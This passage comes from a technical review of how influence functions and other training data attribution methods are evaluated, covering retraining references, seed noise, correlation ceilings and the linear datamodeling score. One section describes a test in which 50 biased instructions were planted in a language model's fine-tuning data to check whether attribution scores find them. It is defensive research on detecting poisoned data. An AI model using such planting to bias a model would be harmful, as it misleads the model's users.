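High scores can also be noise. For one query about the slope of a line, the top document for the 35-billion-parameter model was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. Across 36 shared prompts, the average Pearson correlation between the scores of the paper's two models was only 0.02. Within one model, scores for two similar arithmetic questions could correlate above 0.9. The estimates are far from random for a given model, but their order may not carry over to another model. The two models differed in size and often in the answers they gave, so switching between them is a much larger change than retraining with a new seed.

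In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how each training sample affected induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text. Among samples with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive score. Deleting the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of the heads, while deleting random samples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached a similar strength either way. They also developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the samples. An example with a low score may therefore still contribute, because many low-scoring examples may teach the model the same thing, so that none of them is important on its own.

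All of these figures describe estimated scores, whereas b depends on the reference. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) comes closer to measuring b. Its experiments used small image classifiers trained on 150 MNIST images or 500 CIFAR-10 images. For every pair of a training image and a test image, the researchers estimated the LOO effect from repeated trainings and tested whether it differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 result is what one would expect if nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from noise. Because it is above 0.5, it also suggests that the test was too conservative.

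On MNIST, the average p-value fell to 0.025 when all the models started from the same parameters and differed only in the order of the data. The bulk share for a given dataset therefore depends on which random choices vary between trainings and on how many trainings the researchers average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, found a usable LOO signal for a small network after averaging over seeds.

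The LoRIF test by Li and colleagues gives a rough upper limit, for a language model, on the share b of examples that are in random order. No method can average a ρ above 1 − b³ on randomly chosen examples. LoRIF reached 0.40, so b³ was at most 0.60 and b at most about 0.85. The conditions were favorable because the training set was small, the test used 50 seeds, and each retrained model saw the remaining data in the same batches as the full model. With millions of sequences and a single retraining for each deletion, b is probably much higher, but measuring it directly would take an impractical number of retrainings.

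### The 2020 experiments on fragile influence functions

Retraining for every example takes too much compute, so evaluators pick a few dozen. They have often picked the examples with the highest scores, which leaves out most of the examples with scores near zero. The image-classification experiments of Basu and colleagues are the best-known case and show how much the choice of examples matters.

For each query, Basu and colleagues chose 40 to 100 training examples and removed them one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the already trained parameters, as Koh and Liang did. For most networks, they trained for about 6% of the original number of steps.

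The most informative test used a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For each of several high-loss queries, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 100 top-scored training images in turn and retrained the network. They did the same for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the scores. With weight decay, the top-scored images gave consistently significant correlations, as Koh and Liang had reported, but the correlations for the lower-scored images were much weaker. Even for the top-scored images, Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries, so a result from a single query is weak evidence about a method.

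For larger networks they used the 40 top-scored images and two queries, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. With weight decay, the Spearman correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
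| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations tend to fall from the smallest network to the largest, but each one comes from 40 retrained examples and one query. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 40 examples has a standard error of about 0.16, so many of the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. Weight decay did not always help. Without it, the CIFAR-10 correlation for the highest-loss query rose from 0.63 to 0.73 for VGG13 and from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18.

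Basu and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They picked two test images at random and retrained the model without each of the 50 top-scored training images, one at a time. Both correlations were below 0.15 for each test image. They doubted that removing one image in 1.2 million could change the model measurably, and checked by training the original model for two more epochs on all the data. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes shared by all the retrained models don't affect a ranking, but if extra training moves the loss this far, small differences between runs can easily hide the effect of removing one image. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead.

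Epifano and colleagues found no effect of depth or width on the tiny Iris dataset, but they saw the same decline on larger datasets. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. Their plots of the query's loss during retraining showed sharp jumps on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the network was leaving the minimum where it had started. In that case, the reference measures something other than the small local change that influence functions approximate.

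These experiments used old image models and one retraining per deletion. Li and colleagues later obtained a correlation of 0.40 on GPT2-small, which is higher than most of the MNIST results for the deeper networks, even though GPT2-small has 124 million parameters and the test examples were random rather than top-scored. The averaging over 50 seeds and the small training set probably explain much of the difference. The low ImageNet correlations are therefore weak evidence that influence functions fail on large models in general.

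### Why a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation

Basu and colleagues concluded from the MNIST test that influence estimates are precise only for the top-scored examples. Their data don't quite establish this because, as they note, the scores at the 30th percentile varied less than the top scores, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the estimates are equally accurate.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each reference value equals the estimate plus an error that is unrelated to it. If the estimates have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, then Pearson's correlation is

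r = 1 / √(1 + e²/s²)

If r is 0.90 among the top-scored examples, the spread of the errors, e, is about 0.48 times the spread of the scores, s. If the scores in a second group vary a tenth as much, and the method's average error in units of loss stays the same, e/s is 4.8 and r is only 0.20. For normally distributed values, Spearman's ρ would fall almost as far, from 0.89 to 0.19.

Evaluators can tell the two explanations apart by reporting the typical error in each group alongside the correlation. If the errors are equally large in both groups, the correlation is low for the weaker examples only because their effects are too similar for the method or the reference to rank. If the weaker examples have larger errors than the top-scored ones, their estimates are worse.

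Selection can also raise a correlation. This may have happened in Epifano and colleagues' MNIST plot, where correct signs alone could have produced most of the high ρ.

### Top-scored, random and stratified samples

Testing only top-scored examples can show that a method scored some examples too high, but not that it scored others too low. Suppose 100 training examples strongly affect a query, and a method finds 50 of them and gives the other 50 scores near zero. An evaluator who retrains without the method's top 40 tests only examples that the method found. If the method ranked those 40 in the right order, ρ is 1, even though it missed half of the influential examples.

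Comparing two methods is also unreliable if each is tested on its own top-scored examples. The two correlations then come from different examples with different ranges of effects, so the better method may get the lower correlation.

Sindlinger and colleagues chose the relevant examples before computing any scores, so they could see which ones the scores missed. For a grammatical pattern such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself", they trained one model with all the sentences containing that pattern and one without them, to check that the model had learned the pattern from those sentences. Then they tested whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly. The top-scored sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern. This test checks for a known property of the text and does not measure how much each sentence affects the query, so it complements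 retraining but can't replace it.

Random samples, like the 50 examples in the LoRIF test, avoid the selection problem. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used 500 random training points, although it compared the scores with an approximation to retraining. But the bulk makes up about the same share of a random sample as of the training set. If b is 0.99, 61% of samples of 50 contain no important example, and the correlation then measures only how well the method orders examples that hardly matter.

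A stratified sample combines the two approaches. The evaluator divides the training set into layers, such as the top 1% of scores and the rest, and draws a fixed number of examples at random from each. The next table shows the average ρ for the method from the first illustration, which orders the important 1% of examples perfectly and the other 99% at random. Each sample has 50 examples.

| Sample | Important examples in the sample | Average ρ |
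|---|---|---|
| Top-scored only | 50 | 1.00 |
| Stratified, half from the top 1% | 25 | 0.88 |
| Stratified, a fifth from the top 1% | 10 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.5 on average | 0.03 |

One method can thus get almost any correlation between 0.03 and 1, depending on the proportions of the sample. The correlation follows the formula ρ = 1 − b³, where b is now the share of the sample that comes from the bulk. A correlation from a stratified sample cannot be interpreted unless the evaluator states these proportions.

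Weighting each sampled example by the number of training examples it represents would estimate ρ for the whole training set, but the result would again be about 0.03. Separate correlations for each layer are more useful because they show where the method's ranking agrees with the reference. Here they would be 1 for the top layer and 0 for the rest.

Stratifying by one method's scores still makes its misses hard to find. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the 50 missed examples from above would make up about 0.5% of the lower layer, and a draw of 25 from that layer would include at least one only about 12% of the time. Evaluators comparing several methods can improve the odds by building the top layer from the highest-ranked examples of all the methods. An influential example that one method missed then enters the sample if any other method found it, and evaluators test every method on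 the same examples. An example that all the methods missed can enter only through the random draw from the lower layer.

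## The choice of reference and the noise in it

The number of training examples in the bulk depends on which effect the evaluator measures and how precisely. "Retraining without the example" can mean several procedures, which measure different effects, can rank the same examples differently, and depend on the training seed to different degrees.

### Four kinds of reference

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining from scratch starts from random parameters and trains on everything except one example. The result shows what the model would have been like if that example had never been in the data. Someone deciding whether to buy or delete data needs to know this.

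Koh and Liang, and later Basu and colleagues, continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. With a strictly convex loss, both procedures end at the same minimum. A neural network has many minima, and continued training tends to settle in one near where it started. If the original run stopped early, the extra steps also change the model in ways unrelated to the deletion, as Basu and colleagues saw on ImageNet. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a half-trained classifier of points in a plane. Continued training without one point shifted the whole boundary between the classes to fit the other points better, while the influence estimate predicted a change only near the deleted point.

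An evaluator can also keep the training path fixed, with the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, and give the example less weight each time it appears. Unrolled differentiation calculates the effect of this change without retraining, by differentiating through the whole run. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as example z loses weight. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* gives a rule for updating r at each training step:

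r_new = (I − ηH) · r + (η/B) · ∇L(z) if z is in the batch

r_new = (I − ηH) · r if it is not

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The rate r starts at zero. Each time z appears in a batch, it adds a term to r in the direction of z's gradient, and the curvature at later steps shrinks or redirects that term. The dot product of the final r and the query's gradient, divided by n, is the predicted change in the query's loss. This reference shows how one run would have ended with less weight on z. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this reference after long enough training.

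The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Bae and colleagues introduced, starts from the finished parameters θₛ and looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z; θ) + (δ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The divergence D measures how far the model's output on training input xᵢ has moved from its original output. For a squared-error loss, it is proportional to the squared distance between the two. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last keeps the parameters close to their original values. Without the middle term, θₛ would already minimise the objective, so any movement under further optimisation is due to z. The PBRF therefore shows how the model would change if it had to fit z less well while keeping its other predictions much the same.

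| Reference | Starting parameters | Question it answers | Other influences on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO from scratch | Random | What if z had never been in the data? | The training seed |
| Continued training | Final | What if training went on without z? | The extra training and the order of the new batches |
| Fixed training path | Those of the original run | How would this run have ended with less weight on z? | None within the run, but another run may give another answer |
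| PBRF | Final | What if the model had to fit z less well and otherwise stay the same? | The strength of the penalty, δ |

### The same estimates against three references

Bae and colleagues traced the gap between influence functions and LOO retraining to five sources. Influence functions describe changes near the trained parameters, while LOO retraining starts from scratch. Influence functions also usually include a damping term, which makes the Hessian invertible but penalises movement away from those parameters. They assume that training has finished, replace the network with a linear approximation, and solve the resulting equations only approximately.

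The size of each source is how far it moved the model's outputs on the training data, measured on tasks from tabular regression to a two-layer language model. The starting point, the damping penalty and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, the linear approximation and the rough solution contributed at most a tenth as much.

They also deleted 20 random training images from an MNIST training set, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates with three references. The Spearman correlations were:

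| Network | LOO from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The difference between the outer columns is too large and consistent to be chance. But with 20 deletions, the standard error of a correlation between unrelated rankings is about 0.23, so the correlations in the LOO column are compatible with anything from no relation to a moderate one. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, while the Spearman correlation was 0.52. Basu and colleagues found a similar gap for LeNet.

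### Whether the PBRF rescues influence functions

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not inherently fragile. They argued that the scores accurately estimate a different quantity from the one LOO retraining measures, and that the PBRF can replace LOO retraining as the standard for judging them. Many researchers have since used it this way. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) lists examples from work on inverse-curvature solvers, function-space approximations and influence estimates for language models. The language-model example is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which used the PBRF as the reference in a test on 500 random training points.

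The PBRF gives developers a precise target, so they can check whether a better solver or curvature approximation brings the scores closer to it. But high agreement is partly due to how the PBRF is defined, because replacing its network with a linear approximation and its loss with a quadratic one gives exactly the damped influence function. A correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that these approximations did little harm, but not that the scores predict what happens when somebody removes data and trains a new model. Raising the loss on an example the network has already learned is different from never training on it, because the example may have affected everything the network learned afterwards.

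Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions don't depend on exact LOO effects, and they show that the PBRF can help find mislabelled examples. This is a reasonable defence when the goal is to find suspicious labels, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what deleting a data source would do.

Switching the reference from LOO to the PBRF in the table changed both the quantity being measured and the noise in it. Each LOO value came from a single retraining, so it contained the noise of that retraining. The PBRF starts from the same model that produced the influence scores, so the PBRF values and the scores share whatever is peculiar to that model. Part of the rise from 0.01 to 0.99 may therefore come from a less noisy reference rather than from a better match to what the influence scores estimate.

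Later experiments with averaged LOO effects support this reading. LoRIF's correlation of 0.40 was with a reference that Li and colleagues had averaged over 50 seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports that the correlation with LOO retraining approached 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds. Gradient-based scores could not correlate this well with LOO effects if the two were unrelated.

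*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, by Nguyen, Seo and Oh, found evidence that the methods and LOO measure different things. The researchers averaged both the LOO effects and the estimated scores over ten initialisations, and none of the methods they tested correlated with LOO. The estimates did correlate with the change in the query's loss after one extra training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that gradient-based methods describe a small local change to the model, whereas LOO retraining changes the whole course of training. However, ten initialisations may have been too few to remove the noise, so we also can't tell from this result whether the methods measure something different from LOO or the reference was too noisy.

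LOO retraining can also miss the joint effect of training points, which is a separate problem from noise. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary depends on two neighbouring training points. Removing either point leaves the boundary almost unchanged, because the other still holds it in place, but removing both moves it a long way. Each point therefore has a LOO effect near zero, even though the pair has a large effect. Averaging over more retrainings would not reveal this joint effect, because each retraining removes only one of the two points. Sindlinger and colleagues cite both this problem and noise as reasons to doubt LOO as a target.

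### How well two retrainings agree

K and Søgaard measured how much LOO effects depend on the seed. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. They computed the LOO effect of every training image on every test image, and repeated this with four sets of starting parameters. The full model and the models with one image missing always started from the same parameters, and the data order stayed fixed.

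The leave-one-out (LOO) effects from two initialisations had a Pearson correlation of 0.043 and a Spearman correlation of 0.037, averaged over the test images and the six pairs of initialisations, though the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped more than expected by chance. Changing the order of the data or the batch size gave similar results, as did repeating the experiment on CoMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters.

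| What changed between the trainings | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CoMNIST, Pearson | CoMNIST, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Order of the data | 0.112 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

The classifiers were right on 95% to 100% of test images. On such an easy task, removing one training image probably has almost no effect on most queries, which would lower the agreement between two retrainings. Agreement might be higher on harder tasks.

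K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out (LOO) retraining is not a gold standard. They recommended averaging a method's scores over several trained models and judging the method by whether it detects deliberately poisoned training data. But averaging over several retrainings can improve the reference too. Low agreement between single retrainings shows that one retraining is too few, but it does not by itself show that expected LOO effects are meaningless.

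Their data also show that stable scores can still be poor ones. GradCos scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.955 between initialisations on MNIST, far above that of LOO, yet GradCos was among the worst methods at detecting poisoned examples. A method that ignored the trained model and ranked the examples by file name would be perfectly stable.

Nguyen and colleagues tested significance separately for 135,000 pairs of a training image and a test image on MNIST and 250,000 on CIFAR-10. For each pair, they took losses from 50 versions of the full model and 50 versions of the model without the training image. Each set of 50 came from ten training runs, with five late checkpoints per run. They then used a t-test to compare the average difference in loss with its variation.

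The average p-values reported earlier came from a small two-layer network. Larger models were noisier, even when every run started from the same parameters and differed only in the order of the data. On MNIST, the average p-value for LOO effects rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 with a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer. With random initialisations, GradCos scores again had a much lower average p-value than the LOO effects (0.003 against 0.331), which Nguyen and colleagues called overconfident.

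The p-values are only a rough guide to the noise. The test's variance includes differences between models with different starting parameters, even though the full and reduced models had the same ten starts, and this makes the p-values too large. The test also treats all 2,500 pairs from the two sets of 50 models as independent, which makes the p-values too small. A p-value also depends on the number of runs, because with enough runs almost any nonzero effect becomes significant.

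Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with little noise in most of their experiments and recommended that evaluators concentrate on them. A good method should agree more closely with the reference on such pairs, because the seed has less effect on their order. But the evaluator has to select the pairs with one set of trainings and compute the correlation with another. Otherwise the selection will favor pairs whose effects happened to look large and consistent.

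### How noise lowers a correlation

Measurement errors weaken, or attenuate, the correlation between two quantities. According to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct a correlation for these errors.

Let T be an example's expected influence, the average of its LOO effect over all training seeds. One retraining gives T plus a random error that has nothing to do with T or with the method's score X. The noise-to-signal ratio, λ, is the variance of this error divided by the variance of T across the examples. Averaging R retrainings with independent seeds divides the error variance by R, so the reference has variance

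Var(reference) = Var(T) · (1 + λ/R)

The error adds nothing to the covariance with X, because the two are unrelated. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r(X, reference) = r(X, T) / √(1 + λ/R)

A perfect method has r(X, T) = 1, so the highest correlation it can expect is 1/√(1 + λ/R). This is the ceiling.

As an illustration, suppose that the seed contributes 100 times as much variance as the data, so λ = 100. With one retraining per example, the ceiling is 1/√101, or about 0.10. A method whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the expected influence would get 0.05. A test on 50 examples could not tell the two methods apart. To raise the ceiling to a chosen value c, one needs

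R = λ · c² / (1 − c²)

For c = 0.9, this is about 427 retrainings per example. Testing 50 examples would take 21,777 trainings, including the full models.

| Retrainings averaged | Ceiling at λ = 100 | Ceiling at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 427 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Testing more examples does not raise the limit that noise in the reference places on the correlation. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the general point that, when observations contain errors, "no mere increase in the number of observations" can reduce the gap between the observed correlation and the true one. Retraining without another 500 examples would only measure the lowered correlation more precisely. To get closer to the true correlation, the evaluator has to repeat the measurement for the same examples.

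Only noise that differs between examples counts towards λ. An error in the loss of a shared full model, for example, shifts every LOO effect equally. Sharing the seed can remove more of the noise. For each seed, Li and colleagues gave the full and reduced models the same starting parameters, kept the batches the same and used deterministic algorithms. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Pairing the runs this way loses much of its value if a tiny difference early in training grows into a large one.

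The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation. If the scores and effects are normally distributed, Spearman's ceiling is slightly lower, at 0.095 for one retraining and 0.89 for 427, and raising it to 0.9 takes about 470 retrainings. With the skewed distributions common in influence estimation, Spearman's ceiling can be far lower. Suppose half a percent of the examples raise the query's loss by 10 units when removed, another half percent lower it by 10, and the rest have no effect. If the seed error has a standard deviation of 1 unit, λ is 1 and the Pearson ceiling is 0.71. But the reference orders 99% of the examples at random, so even the exact expected influences would get a Spearman correlation of only 0.17.

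### The ceiling and the agreement between seeds

Evaluators sometimes retrain twice, correlate the two sets of LOO effects, and treat the result as the best score a method could get. This puts the limit too low. Both columns in that comparison contain seed noise, whereas a perfect method would bring noise into the comparison only through the reference. If each column comes from a single retraining, the expected agreement between them is

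agreement = 1 / (1 + λ)

and the ceiling for a noise-free predictor of the expected influence is its square root:

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + λ) = √agreement

K and Søgaard's agreement of 0.043 therefore implies a Pearson ceiling of about 0.21 and a λ of about 22. Roughly 95 retrainings per example would raise the ceiling to 0.9. On CoMNIST, an agreement of 0.008 implies a ceiling of 0.09, and reaching 0.9 would take around 530 retrainings per example. These figures are approximate because they come from six pairs of initialisations and assume the same λ for every query. Even so, a method with a correlation of 0.15 against one of these references could be quite accurate.

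The square-root rule assumes that the method's scores are independent of the seed errors in the reference. A method that analyses the same training run as the reference can capture some of those errors and exceed this ceiling. Unrolled differentiation, for example, follows the starting parameters and batches of one run, so it might predict the LOO effects of that run better than their average over many runs. Li and colleagues computed scores on all 50 full models and averaged them, so their scores and reference also shared seeds. The evaluator should say whether the scores and the reference share seeds, since a high correlation on shared seeds may not carry over to new ones.

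Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, used the agreement between two retrainings as a "reference upper limit of performance". Their method, VIF, extends influence functions to losses that do not split into one term per training example. In one test, a model learned a position for each of the 34 members of a karate club from random walks through the network of their social ties. They then compared VIF's scores with the effects of removing each member and retraining.

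VIF's Pearson correlation with retraining was 0.407, and two retrainings with different seeds correlated at 0.419. By the square-root rule, a noise-free method could reach a correlation of up to √0.419, or 0.65. VIF reached 63% of that maximum, although the paper describes it as close to the upper limit.

VIF computes its scores from one trained model, so they contain seed noise as well, which allows a more favorable interpretation. If the scores were right on average but as noisy as a retraining, their expected correlation with the reference would be 0.419, almost exactly what VIF achieved. Averaging the scores over many trained models would show which interpretation is correct, because the correlation should rise towards 0.65 if noise in the scores is the problem and stay near 0.41 if they are wrong on average.

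The paper's appendix shows that the agreement between two retrainings is not an upper limit on a method's correlation with retraining. On a neural network for predicting patient survival, VIF had a correlation of 0.238 with retraining, while two retrainings agreed at 0.219. The ceiling is the square root of that agreement, here 0.47. In two tests on ranking search results, retrainings agreed at 0.999, so the seed hardly mattered. VIF's correlations of 0.823 and 0.906 in these tests fall well short of a ceiling close to 1, and the shortfall must come from errors in the scores, although Deng, Tang and Ma describe VIF as matching retraining in every setting.

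### Removing groups to strengthen the signal

When more retraining would take too much compute, an evaluator can remove groups of examples instead of single ones, which makes the effects larger while the noise from the training seed stays about the same. How much this helps depends on which examples are in each group.

Suppose again that λ is 100 for single examples, and that the effects of the examples in a group add up. In groups of 25 unrelated examples, positive and negative effects partly cancel. The variance of the group effects is 25 times that of single effects, so λ falls to 4 and the ceiling for one retraining rises from 0.10 to 0.45. If all the examples in a group have the same effect, the variance is 25², or 625, times that of single effects, so λ falls to 0.16 and the ceiling rises to 0.93.

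Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, chose groups of the second kind because averaging enough runs would have taken too much computation. They wanted to know whether two effects are correlated: the change in a query's loss when a training example is removed, and the change in that training example's loss when the query is added to the training data. If they are, one can estimate the first from the second, which takes less computation when there are few queries and many training examples.

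For logistic regression, where the seed hardly matters, they could compare single examples. For a convolutional network, they randomly mislabelled half the training data and divided it into 30 groups, whose share of wrong labels rose in equal steps from 0% to 100%. The correlations between the two directions were:

| Comparison | Measure | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples, logistic regression | Pearson | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
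| Single examples, logistic regression | Spearman | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.807 |
| Groups, convolutional network | Pearson | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| Groups, convolutional network | Spearman | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

Both columns of numbers in the group test came from noisy training. If the noise was equally strong in each, a Pearson correlation of 0.964 means that λ was about 0.04 or less, so grouping did make the seed's effect small. But it also made the ranking much easier, because the groups differed mainly in how many wrong labels they contained. Counting these might have produced nearly the same order. A score of 0.99 on such groups shows that a method can recognise bad data in bulk, but not whether it can rank correctly labelled examples or find the most influential ones within a group.

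The single-example results show that a low Spearman correlation can have causes other than seed noise. Ko and colleagues attribute the gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations to tied ranks in a dense region of similar values, which lower the Spearman correlation much as the bulk does.

### Whether there is one correct order

Averaging over seeds assumes that the evaluator wants to rank examples by their average effect. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) argue in *F-INE* that training randomness leaves no single correct order. They imagine two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one training run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. Both have an average effect of 0.1 points.

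Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the example with the reliable effect, while someone who plans to train many models and keep the best gains more by removing the one with the less reliable effect. A reference built from one retraining would rank the reliable example first 90% of the time. With ten retrainings, the reliable example would come first 35% of the time and second 26% of the time, and the two would tie in the remaining 39%. More retrainings would bring the averages closer together but would not reveal an order, because the two examples have the same expected effect.

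*Distributional Training Data Attribution* gives a related example from a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from one run to the next. The first point therefore ranks highest by average effect, while its neighbor ranks highest by change in the whole distribution of predictions.

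Panda and colleagues define an example's influence by how easily one can tell, from a result such as the query's loss, whether the example was in the training data. Each example then has a curve showing how often one would miss its removal at each permitted rate of false alarms. If two examples' curves cross, neither is more influential at every rate, so the curves alone don't produce a complete ranking.

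An argument similar to the central limit theorem then restores a ranking. Training consists of many small update steps, and as their number grows, the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart, so each example can have a single signed score, μ. But if removing an example only shifts the query's losses and doesn't change their spread, ranking by μ gives the same order as ranking by the average LOO effect. The two orders can differ when a removal makes training less predictable or has a rare but large effect, which is also when the normal approximation is least convincing.

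In practice, f-INE estimates μ from gradients collected during one training run, not from repeated retraining. To test it, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to the data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. More than 60% of these instructions appeared in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. One subtly biased instruction scored 2.64 with f-INE and only 0.04 with LESS, because its gradients strongly resembled the query's at a few checkpoints and hardly at all at the others. Using more than the average similarity therefore helped to find planted data. The test had no reference ranking from retraining, so it can't show whether f-INE also orders ordinary examples better than LESS does.

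## Ranking retrained subsets instead of single examples

Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK* (2023). It uses models that are each retrained without a large random part of the training set, usually half, so that the effect of the data stands out from seed noise.

### Computing the score

An evaluator computes a method's LDS in five steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. The share of the training set in each subset is the subset fraction, α.
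2. Train a model on each subset, usually with several seeds, and record its average output on every query.
3. For one query, add up the method's influence scores for the examples in each subset.
4. Compute Spearman's ρ between the M sums and the M outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other queries and average the results.

Retraining takes most of the computing time, but the same retrained models serve every query and every method.

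The next table applies steps 3 and 4 to the six made-up training points from the earlier worked example, assuming that their effects are additive. The output is the negative loss, up to a constant, so a model trained on more helpful points has a higher output.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output | Rank by sum | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
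| B, C, E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C, D, F | 4 | −7 | 4 | 6 |
| A, D, E | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| B, E, F | 1 | −5 | 6 | 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71.

Some papers describe the test in terms of what each subset leaves out. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), for example, measures how much each retrained model's output differs from that of a model trained on all the data. Subtracting the same baseline from every output does not change the ranks, so the correlation stays the same.

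### From datamodels to TRAK

The LDS grew out of an attempt to predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every test image they recorded the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. They then fitted a linear regression for each test image to predict the margin from the list of training images in the subset, with one weight per training image. This regression is called a linear datamodel, and its weights are influence scores learned directly from retraining.

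Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels on new random subsets, training 100 models on each to average out the effect of the random seed. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins, pooled over all test images, was above 0.99. Pooling can inflate this figure because some images have much higher margins than others whatever the subset. If the average margin varied ten times as much between images as one image's margin varied between subsets, a predictor that output each image's average for every subset would get a pooled correlation of 0.995. They also plotted three individual images and found a strong linear relation for each, so their result does not come only from pooling. The LDS avoids the problem by computing a separate correlation for each query.

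Park and colleagues turned this test into a benchmark for any method that gives each training example a score. They used 100 random halves of the training set, five models per subset and 2,000 queries. Vary and colleagues have since released larger collections of retrained models, also trained on random halves:

| Source | Model and data | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
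| Park and colleagues | Several, including ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Vary and colleagues | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Vary and colleagues | BERT on QNLI, a question-answering dataset | 400 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 |

The evaluator also has to choose which output to record. For classifiers, Park and colleagues used log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. They avoided the loss because it is far from linear in the training examples, so no sum of scores can predict it well. For the same reason, they removed a nonlinear function just before BERT's final layer, which raised the LDS. An LDS therefore depends partly on the output and the model, as well as the quality of the scores.

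### Which examples count most

Spearman's ρ weights every subset equally, but some training examples count more than others. Their weights are easiest to calculate for a Pearson version of the LDS, computed over all possible subsets of a given size.

Let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Let xᵢ be the example's estimated score and yᵢ its true influence. The method predicts Σxᵢzᵢ, and if the effects add up, the output is Σyᵢzᵢ plus a constant. Each zᵢ has variance α(1 − α). Because all subsets have the same size, including one example leaves slightly less room for the others, so any two of the z's have covariance −α(1 − α)/(n − 1). Adding up the terms for all pairs gives

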